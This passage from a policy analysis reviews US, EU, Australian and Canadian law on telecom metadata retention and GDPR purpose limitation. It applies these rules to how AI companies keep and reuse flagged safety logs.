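By February 2009 the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports identifying 2,549 phone numbers, and the government cited three preliminary investigations that followed. Walton accepted that discovering an unknown terrorist in the United States would be of immense value, but he wrote that merely opening a preliminary investigation did not seem particularly significant.

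The oversight board examined the programme more thoroughly in January 2014, with access to classified material. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A month earlier, a review group appointed by President Obama had found that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks", as the Cato Institute notes.

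The successor programme was little more useful. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that from 2015 to 2019 the NSA issued 15 intelligence reports that drew on the call records, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have (Setzer 2020). After one of them, agents vetted a person and took no further action. The other provided new information about a known phone number and led to the programme's only significant investigation in that period.

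In defence of the collection, the NSA told the surveillance court that terrorists disguise their communications and that only an archive would expose the disguise. The PCLOB's 2020 report gives an example. A suspect, A, calls an intermediary, B, who calls a terrorist leader, C. With one hop from A, investigators see only B's unknown number and may lack the suspicion they need to go further. With two hops, they see that A and C may be communicating through B.

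The example supports allowing a second hop, but it doesn't justify storing the whole country's call records, since phone companies can run a two-hop search on their own records. Defenders could also say that an archive is like insurance, worth having even in years when nothing happens. That is a fair answer to critics who count only foiled plots, but the board's 2014 test was broader. Any concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation would have met it, and after more than seven years under court orders the government could not show one.

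### The sunset clause

Section 215 had a sunset clause, meaning it would expire on a set date unless Congress renewed it. The first date was December 31, 2005, and Congress had renewed the section seven times by 2011. These votes were a weak check on the phone programme while it remained secret.

The same expiry clause became far more effective after the leak. In November 2014, senators who wanted to keep the programme blocked a reform bill, which got 58 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed. Once the clause's deadline arrived in June 2015, they could no longer keep the existing law by blocking bills, and the USA FREEDOM Act passed at the beginning of that month.

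Section 215 was next due to expire in December 2019, but Congress extended it to March 15, 2020. The Trump administration asked for permanent renewal, although the NSA had already closed the programme. Congress did not agree on a renewal, and Section 215 expired. The law returned to its narrower 1998 form, except for investigations that had begun before the expiry. The 1998 version covers common carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies, so it probably doesn't cover an AI company. The government may still be able to obtain the company's logs under other surveillance powers.

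A law on AI safety logs with a sunset clause would also need to require officials to report how they had used the logs. Otherwise lawmakers could renew the power without knowing how it was being used, as many did with Section 215 in 2010 and 2011.

### The oversight board since 2025

Congress set up PCLOB in its present form in 2007, following a recommendation by the 9/11 Commission. The board cannot halt a programme, and its 2014 report appeared only after the leak. It had influence because it published an informed account that others could use. The Second Circuit, for example, adopted several of the board's arguments.

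In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, including Felten, the ACLU's former expert witness. This left one member, too few for a quorum. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that Felten and a colleague, Travis LeBlanc, sued. The case went to Judge Walton, who had written the 2009 order. In May 2025 he ruled the dismissals illegal because they would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

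The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's ruling while it considered the government's appeal. It then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided one about another agency (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that at the end of June 2026 the Supreme Court held that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. This makes it much harder for Felten and LeBlanc to win. In November, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the appeals court to protect the board. If the government wins, a president will be free to dismiss the people who review the government's use of surveillance records, and could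 just as freely dismiss members of a federal board set up to review its use of AI safety logs.

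## Laws requiring telecoms companies to keep everyone's records

The USA FREEDOM Act left call records with American phone companies but did not tell the companies how long to keep them. Other governments have ordered companies to store metadata about every customer in case the police need it later. They usually justify this as a way to fight serious crime, and courts and parliaments have had to decide how to limit the records to that purpose. The European Union's highest court has set the most detailed rules, including, since 2024, one about how companies build their databases.

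### The EU directive of 2006

EU law generally required telecoms companies to erase or anonymize metadata once they no longer needed it to transmit a communication. The Data Retention Directive of 2006, which followed the bombings in Madrid and London, made an exception. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the directive required each member state to make companies keep the types of data it listed for between six months and two years.

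The data showed who had contacted whom, when, for how long, by what kind of service and on what device. For mobile phones, the data also showed the phone's location. The directive covered phone calls, internet access, email and internet telephony, but not the content of messages or the web pages a customer read.

Under Article 1, companies stored the data to help authorities detect and prosecute serious crime, "as defined by each Member State in its national law". The EU standardized what companies stored but let each government decide which crimes justified access. In 2011 the EU's data protection supervisor warned that far too many authorities were using the data for far too many purposes, according to a summary on Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. The European Commission's own evaluation that year found that about 90% of the data authorities obtained was no more than six months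 old, which made the two-year maximum hard to defend.

### Why the Court of Justice struck the directive down

The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and thousands of Austrian applicants challenged the national laws that put the directive into effect. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice declared the directive itself invalid.

The court began by noting that the records show whom a customer contacts, how often, and the time and place of each communication, according to *CJEU declares Data Retention Directive invalid* by the London barristers' chambers 5RB. Together, these details allow very precise conclusions about someone's habits, movements and relationships. The court held that storing the records interferes with the rights to private life and to data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, even if nobody ever looks at them, and that police access is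 a further interference.

Interference with these rights can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than strictly necessary. The court accepted that fighting serious crime is a legitimate aim and that stored metadata can help. It also found that the directive left the core of both rights intact, partly because companies did not keep the content of communications. But the directive went further than strictly necessary. *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2014) describes the interference as "wide-ranging and particularly serious". It affected every customer, including people with no connection to any crime, and made no exception for lawyers or others bound by professional secrecy. The directive also set a retention period of between six months and two years without giving any criterion for choosing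 its length.

The court found these gaps in the rules on access and use:

- The directive did not confine later use of the data to precisely defined serious offences.
- It set no conditions that an authority had to meet before obtaining data, and left the procedure to each state.
- It did not limit the number of people who could see the data.
- It did not require a court or other independent body to approve access in advance.

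The judges also objected that companies could take cost into account when deciding how well to protect the data, that they did not have to destroy it irreversibly at the end of the period, and that they could store it outside the EU, where European supervisors might have no control.

With so many faults on the list, governments could hope that better rules on access would save the rest of the scheme.

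### Which retention laws survive

The day after the 2014 judgment, the phone company Tele2 told Sweden's regulator that it would stop keeping the data. Swedish law still required six months of retention, and the regulator ordered Tele2 to resume. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), which also dealt with a British law, the Court of Justice held that a state may not order "general and indiscriminate" retention of metadata to fight crime, but may order targeted retention where objective evidence links particular people or places to serious crime. The court also required national laws to include the safeguards it had found missing in 2014. Police may obtain the data only for serious crime, and normally only about suspects. Except in emergencies, they need prior approval from a court or independent body, and the authorities must eventually notify the people affected.

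Governments replied that nobody knows in advance who will commit a crime or where. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French and Belgian law, the court kept the ban but allowed exceptions that depend on how serious the purpose is. A state that faces a serious present or foreseeable threat to national security may order companies to keep everyone's metadata for a limited time, subject to independent review. To fight serious crime, it may order them to keep everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. To fight any crime, it may order them to keep customers' names and contact details.

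Under the 2020 ruling, an authority may in principle use retained data only for the purpose that justified keeping them, or for a more important one. In an Irish murder case in April 2022, the court rejected the argument that police investigating serious crime should be able to use data kept for national security. This rule is the closest that retention law comes to a ban on reuse for other purposes, and it binds the police as well as the companies.

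Germany tried to comply by requiring companies to keep less data. Its law set a limit of ten weeks for most metadata and four weeks for location, left out email, and allowed access only under strict conditions. In *SpaceNet* (2022) the court held that this was still general retention, because even a few weeks of such data can reveal a great deal about a person, and that strict access rules could not make up for the interference with people's rights caused by storing it. The Second Circuit had reached a similar result in *ACLU v. Clapper* by interpreting a statute that Congress could change, whereas the European court relied on fundamental rights, which ordinary legislation cannot override.

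### Watertight separation

The French agency Hadopi, now part of the regulator Arcom, sent warnings to people who shared copyrighted films and music online. Copyright holders' agents collected file sharers' IP addresses and passed them to Hadopi, which then asked internet providers for the matching names. The 2020 ruling allowed states to make providers keep everyone's IP addresses only to combat serious crime or threats to security, and few people would consider sharing a film to be either.

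The court ruled on this system on April 30, 2024. It reasoned that IP addresses are sensitive mainly because someone can combine them with other data to trace what a person does online. If providers store them in a way that prevents this, retention need not be a serious interference. In that case, states may require general retention of IP addresses to combat "criminal offences in general", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21* (2024).

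The Greek copyright body OPI, in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21*, reports the central condition as a "genuinely watertight separation" of the different categories of data. National law has to ensure that:

- providers store names, IP addresses and other metadata completely apart from one another;
- a secure and reliable computer system enforces the separation;
- when an authority lawfully asks for the name behind an IP address, the provider links the two by a technical process that leaves the separation intact;
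- a public authority other than the one seeking the data regularly checks that the separation works.

Under these conditions, a state can legally require retention only if technical measures prevent the data from being combined. Forbidding employees to combine it is not enough. The provider also has to prove to an outsider that the system works as designed.

The court also limited access. Hadopi's officials may use the addresses to identify suspected infringers but not to trace their browsing. A list of the works someone has shared could still reveal political opinions or sexual orientation, so once Hadopi has linked a person to shared works twice, an independent body must approve before it does so again, and that approval cannot be fully automated.

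After *Hadopi*, EU law allows states to order the following kinds of retention:

| Data companies keep | Purposes that can justify keeping them |
|---|---|
| All customers' names and contact details | Any crime |
| All customers' IP addresses, under watertight separation | Any crime |
| All customers' IP addresses, without that separation | Serious crime and serious threats to public or national security |
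| Traffic and location data about selected people or places | Serious crime and serious threats to public or national security |
| All customers' traffic and location data | A serious present or foreseeable threat to national security, for a limited time |

La Quadrature du Net, which brought the case with three other associations, argued in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) that the court had "considerably watered down" its case law. The group objected that access to IP addresses no longer counts as a serious interference by default, and that an agency can now obtain them automatically, for "petty purposes" and without prior review by a court. *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases*, in the law journal eucrim, also describes a partial departure from the court's earlier strict approach.

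The critics are right that the court lowered the threshold from serious crime to any crime. The best defence of the ruling is that the higher threshold existed because of what combined data reveal, and keeping the categories of data separate prevents them from being combined. But the provider holds all the categories and runs the system that separates them. If outside checks are rare or superficial, the state gets the lower threshold without the protection that was supposed to justify it.

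An AI company could store account names apart from monitor verdicts in the same way and let an outside authority inspect the link between them. The company could still monitor for misuse under a stable pseudonym, looking up the name only when it needed to ban someone or warn the police. But the separation would be less complete than for IP addresses, because people often identify themselves in what they type.

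The European Commission has been preparing a replacement for the 2006 directive and held a public consultation in 2025. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote in *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) that it expected a proposal in 2026. A new directive that again required companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime would fail in court for the same reason as the German law. Rules on IP addresses have a better chance if they include the separation and the outside checks.

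### Australia's list of agencies

Since 2015, Australian law has required phone and internet companies to keep metadata for two years. Agencies can generally obtain the data without a warrant, except to identify a journalist's source. To reassure critics, Parliament cut the number of agencies allowed to use the scheme from about 80 to about 20, mainly police forces and anti-corruption bodies.

But an older statute, the Telecommunications Act 1997, lets a company disclose customer data when another law requires or authorizes it. Many public bodies have general powers to demand documents, and they used those powers to ask phone companies for metadata. When a parliamentary committee reviewed the retention scheme, the Communications Alliance, an industry association whose members receive these requests, reported that at least 80 bodies outside the list had asked for data, including local councils.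 In its October 2020 report, the committee recommended repealing the provision that allowed these disclosures.

The 2015 law restricted who could use its own procedure to get the data, but it left other routes to the same data open. Parliament did close one route, civil lawsuits, in which courts generally cannot order disclosure of metadata that a company keeps solely because of the retention law. If the company also uses the data for billing, it may still have to hand them over. A similar rule for AI safety logs would give the least protection at companies that also use their logs to improve products.

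### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada is close to passing a retention law. The government introduced Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, in March 2026 with a maximum retention period of one year. The House of Commons cut this to six months before passing the bill on June 18. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the Senate passed it with amendments on December 3, by 58 votes to 6, so it has returned to the House.

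Canada's *Bill C-22* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), in the version sent to the Senate, lets the cabinet require "core providers" to retain categories of metadata. These must not reveal what people communicate, which websites they visit or what they do on social media. The cabinet must also be satisfied that each category is "essential" for effective and timely investigations. The bill leaves the list of core providers and the categories of data to later regulations, which Geist (2026) says in *Years of Uncertainty* may take years.

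The government argues that police and the intelligence service CSIS often have legal authority to obtain information that a company cannot produce, so investigations stall or never begin. The Government of Canada's *Supporting Authorized Access to Information Act* (2026), a background paper on this part of the bill, explains that the existing duty to maintain interception capabilities dates from 1995 and covers only voice calls. The government says this part of the bill creates no new power to intercept communications or obtain information.

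An order to produce six months of location data yields nothing if the company never stored it. In an early critique, Geist (2026) wrote that retention ensures "the data exists and is available when sought". Officials have confirmed that they want more than the data companies already hold. According to *The Bill C-22 Surveillance Map* (Geist, 2026), they told senators that the signals between phones and cell towers, which companies do not always keep, could later show where a phone had been.

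Senator Colin Deacon proposed limiting retention under Bill C-22 to metadata that companies already collect. The Senate rejected the limit by 38 votes to 32, according to *The Bill C-22 Metadata Debate* (Geist, 2026). Baltej Dhillon, the bill's sponsor in the Senate, at first did not object to the limit, but then adopted the government's view that it would undermine a key goal of the law. Deacon's proposal would have left companies free to protect customers by collecting less. Without that limit, the government can require a company to create records it has no business reason to hold.

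In *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part 2*, Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026) argue that the bill would turn companies into "quasi-agents of the state" that seize their own customers' data without any suspicion of wrongdoing. They also expect the stored data to attract malicious actors and think the bill could drive privacy-protecting services such as the messaging app Signal out of Canada. The theft of call records in the Salt Typhoon hacks partly supports their concern about security. When Deacon raised the risk of keeping more data for longer, Dhillon replied that officials did not believe the risk was real.

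Compared with European case law, which does not bind Canada, the bill places few limits on how the data can be used. Core providers could have to keep data on every customer for ordinary criminal investigations, which the Court of Justice has forbidden since 2016. A judge must approve an order for the data, as European case law requires, but reasonable suspicion of any federal offence is enough. The bill's section on retention neither requires companies to store the data separately from their commercial records nor restricts how they use it.

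The Senate's national security committee added a general limit that would require the cabinet and the public safety minister to be satisfied that every obligation they impose is necessary and proportionate. *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that the committee passed this amendment by ten votes to two, over the sponsor's objection. The House can still reject it.

### AI companies under the Canadian bill

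AI companies almost certainly count as electronic service providers under Bill C-22. The definition covers anyone who provides people in Canada with a service that involves creating, recording, storing, processing or transmitting information in electronic form, and a chatbot does all of these. According to *Surveillance By Design* (Geist, 2026), officials acknowledged at the first Senate hearing that the bill could reach AI services, and the public safety minister described the term "electronic service provider" as "deliberately broad".

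The retention regulations apply only to core providers, which the minister described as telecommunications, satellite and social media companies, so they do not by themselves oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to retain anything. But the minister can impose the same duties on any other electronic service provider by an order lasting up to two years, if the Intelligence Commissioner, a quasi-judicial official, approves. The company needs permission to reveal that it is subject to such an order. An AI company could therefore promise its customers that it keeps no records and later have to keep some in secret.

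The order could cover metadata, such as the times of a user's sessions and the internet addresses they came from. It could not require the company to keep prompts and answers, because these are content. Classifier scores should also be excluded. The bill defines content to include the "purpose" of the information a user transmits, and a score that marks a chat as a request for a weapon reveals that purpose.

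The exclusions limit only what a company must retain. Police with a suitable warrant or production order could still demand prompts and scores that the company had kept for its own safety work, and the minister could order the company to build tools for extracting them. A company would not have to decrypt logs if its customers held the only keys. On December 3, the Senate voted 49 to 13 against a broader ban on compelling providers to decrypt data or weaken encryption under this part of the bill.

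## Purpose limitation in European data protection law and how it is enforced

Unlike Canada's bill, European Union law restricts how companies may use the records they keep, including chatbot logs and telephone records. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies purpose limitation to nearly all the personal data held by companies and most of that held by public bodies. A company that breaches the rule can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But companies can weaken the rule by describing their purposes broadly, and governments can override it by passing a law.

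### The rule and its five-factor test

Article 5(1)(b) bans incompatible reuse and also requires an organisation to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The Court of Justice explained in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (*Digi*, 2022) that the organisation must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data. The organisation must also be able to prove that it complied.

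A new purpose is not automatically unlawful. Article 6(4) tells the organisation to decide whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one by considering at least five factors:

- any link between the two purposes;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, especially whether they reveal such things as health, political opinions or criminal convictions;
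- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

Under an explanatory passage in the GDPR, people's reasonable expectations also matter. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Principles Relating to Processing* interprets these as what people had to expect when the organisation collected the data. An AI company therefore can't justify a new use of last year's logs simply by rewriting its privacy policy.

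The factors largely come from *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that advised on EU data protection law until 2018. An early draft of the GDPR contained a broad exception to the compatibility requirement, and the Working Party asked legislators to delete it and adopt a list of factors. It also stressed that an organisation cannot justify an incompatible use by finding a new legal ground for it. For example, a company with a legitimate interest in training a model could not rely on that interest alone to train on data it had collected for something else.

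### How specific a purpose must be

The compatibility test works only if the original purpose is clear. A company that collects data "for business purposes" could call almost any later use compatible. The Working Party wanted purposes described in enough detail to show which uses they include and exclude. It listed "marketing purposes", "future research" and "IT-security purposes" as examples of descriptions that are usually too vague.

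"Safety" is also too vague a purpose. At an AI company, it can mean stopping a user who wants to build a bomb, preventing bad medical advice, protecting the company from lawsuits or studying long-term risks from AI. These tasks need different data, and a company that collected logs for "safety" could reuse them for any of these tasks without declaring a new purpose. A better description would be "to detect and investigate attempts to get help with weapons, cyberattacks or violence, and to enforce account bans". A regulator could then see that it doesn't cover product improvement.

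A company can describe the purpose of its misuse logs narrowly with little loss of safety, even though nobody can list every danger in advance. If a new kind of attack appears, searching existing logs for it should pass the compatibility test because the search is so closely linked to the original purpose. A narrow description also makes unrelated uses much harder to defend.

### The exceptions

The GDPR allows an organisation to skip the five factors in three situations.

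One is consent. It must be specific and freely given, so a sentence buried in the terms of service is not enough, and the user can withdraw it later. Consent also covers only the person who gives it. When a user describes a plan to hurt a former colleague, the log also contains personal data about the colleague, who has not consented.

Another exception applies when EU or national law provides for the new use. The law must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the interests listed in Article 23. These include national security, public security, the prosecution of crime, taxation, public health and the enforcement of civil claims. The list covers most of the reasons a government might want a safety log.

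The remaining exception covers archiving in the public interest, research and statistics. Article 89 requires safeguards, including the use of anonymous data where that would serve the purpose. The Working Party recommended "functional separation", under which nobody uses data held for research or statistics to make decisions about the people it describes. An AI company could use such data to count how many flagged chats each month concerned biological weapons, but not to decide what to charge a particular customer.

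### Four uses of a flagged conversation

Suppose a company tells its users that it keeps flagged conversations to detect misuse. It later considers using them to train a safety classifier, to train its general model, to target advertising, or to help an immigration authority that has asked for them. The nature of the data is the same each time and counts against reuse, because flagged chats often concern health, politics or possible crimes. The other four factors distinguish the uses:

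| Factor | Safety classifier | General model | Advertising | Immigration authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to detecting misuse | Close | Weak | None | None |
| Users' expectations | Likely to expect it | Unlikely, especially after opting out of training | Would not expect it | Would not expect it |
| Consequences | Better detection, some false flags | The model may repeat private details | Profiling based on private worries | Possible detention or deportation |
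| Safeguards | Names removed, access limited | Filtering before training; removal afterwards is hard | Weak, since the advert must reach the same person | Few, once the authority has the name |
| Probable result | Compatible | Incompatible without consent | Incompatible without consent | Incompatible unless a law provides for it |

The classifier is the easiest case, because it does the job the company kept the chats for. But the company would need a separate justification for using health and other sensitive data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

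Training the general model on flagged chats is the most debatable reuse. A company could argue that the chats teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, and if it used them only for that, the link to the original purpose would be fairly close. Using them to make the model a better writer or salesperson would be further from that purpose. Anthropic's policy on training with flagged chats is easier to defend where it covers detection than where it covers safety research in general.

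Reusing data for advertising fails on almost every factor. The Working Party thought that companies would almost always need opt-in consent to profile people for targeted adverts. US regulators reached a similar result on different legal grounds when companies targeted adverts using phone numbers that people had supplied for account security.

A company that volunteered the chats to the immigration authority would probably break the law. The GDPR recognises that a company has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes and threats to public security, but a user's uncertain visa status would often be neither. If a national statute, which the authority's own government could propose, required the company to hand over the chats, the five factors would no longer apply, and the dispute would be about whether the statute was necessary and proportionate.

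### Digi's forgotten database

In April 2018 a server failed at Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. The company copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database and did not delete the copy when the work was finished. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to the data of around 322,000 people and told the company. Digi fixed the flaw, deleted the database and notified the Hungarian data protection authority.

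In May 2020 the authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €250,000. It found that Digi had breached purpose limitation and storage limitation, the rule that organisations may not keep identifiable data longer than their purpose requires. Digi appealed, and the Budapest court asked the Court of Justice how to apply the two rules.

The Court of Justice of the EU held in October 2022 that copying data into a new database is "further processing", even inside the same company, so the purpose of the copying had to be the same as the original purpose or compatible with it. According to Halász's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the court saw a specific link between fixing the customer database and supplying the service customers had paid for, and it thought customers could expect their data to be used this way. But keeping the copy after the tests breached the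 principle of storage limitation.

The Budapest court then annulled the purpose limitation finding. In June 2023, the authority imposed a new fine of 80 million forints (about €208,000) for the storage breach and for poor security, which had let the hacker use a flaw that had been publicly known for nine years.

The ruling covers internal copies, so an engineer at an AI company who moves flagged chats into a research database has started further processing, which the company must be able to justify. However, Halász reports that the Budapest court also suggested that satisfying even one of the five factors could be enough. That can't be right as a general rule, because a company could then encrypt its misuse logs, cite the encryption as a safeguard and use the logs for advertising. Article 6(4) requires organisations to take all the factors into account, and a strong link between the purposes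 justified Digi's tests.

### A mayor, a tax authority and a prosecutor

Even a clear breach of purpose limitation may draw only a small fine. Some residents of a Belgian municipality had been in contact with their mayor about a building matter, which gave the mayor their email addresses. Just before the local elections of October 2018, the mayor used the addresses to send them a campaign message. In May 2019 the Belgian data protection authority fined the mayor €2,000, its first fine under the GDPR. It reasoned that the residents had supplied their addresses for a planning question and that an officeholder in particular should know not to use them for campaigning. It kept the fine low partly because the message had reached few people.

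The Dutch tax authority did far more damage with the Fraud Signalling Facility, a blacklist it kept for years of people its staff suspected of fraud. More than 270,000 people were on it, many without good reason, and some could not get a payment plan for their debts as a result. The authority shut the system down in early 2020. In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million for six breaches. The largest part, €1 million, was for having no legal basis for the list. Another €750,000 was for failing to define the list's purpose specifically in advance. The rest was for recording wrong information, weak security, keeping data too long and consulting its data protection officer too late.

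Because the list had no defined purpose, tax staff had no standard for deciding who belonged on it, when to remove someone or which colleagues should see it. An AI company's list of suspicious accounts could develop in the same way. A flag meant to prompt a reviewer to look at one conversation might later affect whether the user can open a business account, without anyone having decided that it should.

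Case C-180/21, which involved Bulgarian prosecutors, shows how much freedom public authorities have to reuse personal data. The prosecutors collected data about a person as the apparent victim of an offence and later prosecuted the same person over the same events. When that person sued the state over the length of the proceedings, the prosecutors offered the court, as evidence, files they had kept on other complaints. The Court of Justice ruled on both uses in December 2022.

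The switch from victim to defendant came under a separate EU directive on police and criminal justice data. The Court of Justice held that investigating an offence and prosecuting somebody for it are different purposes, but that the change was lawful if legislation authorised it and it was necessary and proportionate. The GDPR applied to the damages suit. The court held that prosecutors could use the files in that suit if national law gave them the task of defending the state's legal and financial interests and they met the regulation's other requirements. The ruling carried no penalty because it only answered questions from a Bulgarian court.

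### Decisions on AI companies

The best-known action against an AI provider is the €15 million fine on OpenAI that Italy's data protection authority announced in December 2024. The authority fined the company mainly because it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people. OpenAI appealed. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and, according to press reports, annulled it in March 2026. In April 2025 the authority also fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million over its legal basis, the information it gave users and its failure to check their ages.

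Both decisions concerned whether the company had a valid reason to process the data at all, and purpose limitation was not the main issue in either. They therefore left open how far a company may go in reusing a conversation that it lawfully keeps for safety.

### Why the rule is hard to enforce

There is no simple count of how often purpose limitation is the main ground for a fine. The law firm CMS keeps a widely used public list of GDPR fines, but the list groups purpose limitation breaches with breaches of the other general principles. Of the three fines for reuse described above, only the Belgian mayor's €2,000 fine was mainly for breaching purpose limitation. Purpose limitation accounted for about a fifth of the Dutch fine and was dropped from the Hungarian case.

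Regulators have good reasons to prefer other grounds. They can prove that a list has no legal basis or that a database lacks proper security without weighing five factors, and the resulting decision is easier to defend in court. Evidence of misuse can also be hard to get. The Belgian residents noticed the misuse because the mayor emailed them, and the Hungarian authority learned of Digi's database from the company after a hacker had found it. Outsiders would need a leak or a regulator's inspection of an AI company's systems to learn that it had trained a model on flagged chats or searched them for sales leads.

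The cases also differ widely in length. The Belgian authority acted within about eight months of the email. The Dutch fine came just over two years after the blacklist closed. Digi's second fine came three years and nine months after the company reported the breach, enough time for an AI company to train and retire several models. Digi could still have challenged that fine.

Purpose limitation restrains companies more than states, an imbalance older than the GDPR. The Article 29 Working Party traced it to two resolutions by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Under the 1973 resolution, private bodies should not use stored data for new purposes without "appropriate authorisation". The 1974 resolution allowed public bodies to change the purpose if a law explicitly permitted it, if a competent authority granted an exception, or even if the data bank's rules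 were amended.

To reuse personal data for a new purpose, a company must meet the compatibility test or obtain consent, while a government can pass a law allowing the reuse. A separate, more permissive directive covers the police, and the GDPR does not apply to national security activities. The GDPR also lets each member state decide whether regulators may fine public bodies. In countries that allow these fines, such as the Netherlands, taxpayers ultimately pay them.

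A law that allows data to be used for a new purpose must still respect fundamental rights, and the Court of Justice can strike it down if it does not. The court did this with the Data Retention Directive, but only after the directive had been in force for eight years. Purpose limitation protects an AI company's users reasonably well against commercial reuse of their logs by the company, but much less against a parliament that passes a law to gain access to them.

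### Extending the rule to trained models

The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, so its protection can end when a company turns the data into something that is no longer personal data. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, gives an example in which psychiatric patients volunteer anonymised records and voice recordings to a university hospital, which trains a model to predict depression or anxiety from speech. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which uses it on people who phone its hotline. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict the sale. It does apply when the insurer analyses a caller, but applicants who need insurance have little choice about consenting.

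Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules to close the gap. The first would allow anyone to train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. The second would allow a developer to train on a dataset only if it can prove why the data were originally collected and keeps to that purpose, even if the data are now anonymous. Developers whose models could be put to dangerous secondary uses would have to register with a supervisory authority. These proposals are meant to make developers accountable, allow public supervision and prevent harm to people who never appeared in the training data.

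The proposal fits safety logs well. A classifier trained on flagged chats to recognise people planning violence could also screen job applicants or rank visitors at a border. Under the GDPR, the company might be able to delete every chat and still sell the classifier, whereas the proposed rules would let it sell the classifier only for detecting misuse.

There are three substantial objections to the proposed rules. First, they are stricter than the GDPR, because they restrict a model to the original purposes and do not mention compatible ones. Taken literally, they could stop a hospital from using its psychiatric model to detect strokes. Second, they suit a diagnostic model far better than a general chatbot, which learns from billions of pages that people wrote for many different reasons. No developer could prove the purpose behind each page. Third, the regulators who would have to enforce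 the new rules already struggle to enforce the existing one. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves describe gross deficits in the enforcement of data protection law.

They reject the complaint that purpose limitation hinders research, arguing that it helps because people can share data more safely if nobody can later use the results against them. This argument is persuasive for patients who volunteer their recordings, but it does not address the problem of general models. The idea would work best as a narrower rule for models built from sensitive or compulsory records, which would include safety logs.

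The gap may also be smaller than the proposal assumes. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. The GDPR would still apply to a safety classifier if someone could extract a user's details from it.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on October 21, 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then agree on a text with the Council, so none of the changes to the GDPR is law yet.

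The most disputed change is a new Article 88bis. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), it would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, without consent. Many companies already rely on that basis, but its use for training AI is legally contested.

noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this a "digital expropriation" and argues that companies could use everything they have collected over decades with virtually no restrictions. noyb is right that the added references to the right to object and to technical safeguards change little, since both duties already exist. But it overstates the lack of restrictions on purpose, because a legitimate interest supplies a legal basis, and under the Working Party's reading a new legal basis does not make an incompatible use compatible. The Commission's proposal also stated that all the GDPR's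 other requirements and principles would continue to apply. The practical danger is that companies will treat the article as permission for any reuse that involves AI, and that regulators will rarely have the evidence to challenge them.

A less noticed amendment would change Article 5(1)(b) itself, which now says that research and statistics "shall not be considered to be incompatible" with the original purpose. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would declare them compatible regardless of the five factors, subject to safeguards. The effect would depend largely on what counts as research. The draft requires researchers to work autonomously and independently, but it lets private companies carry out the research and use its results commercially. An AI company's safety researchers might meet that standard when they study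 flagged chats. A product team would find it much harder, unless the company could describe the team's work as research too.

The Council's version protects sensitive data more than the Commission's does. Both would make an exception for small amounts of such data that end up in developers' training sets by accident. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that an earlier Council draft did not apply this exception to data collected through prompts, and the June draft likewise excluded data that people provide to an AI system while using it. Under these drafts, a company could not rely on the exception to train on users' medical worries in its safety logs.

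White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. Under the Commission's wording, logs with the names replaced by codes would not have been personal data for a recipient who could not reasonably identify the users, so purpose limitation would not have applied to that recipient. The Council kept the existing definition but added rules on pseudonymisation. Under the June draft, coded data may sometimes be unidentifiable to an outsider. If that outsider passes the data to someone who might be able to identify the users, the GDPR applies again to the transfer and to whatever the new recipient does with it.

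## Security data used for advertising, and AI companies' reuse of conversations

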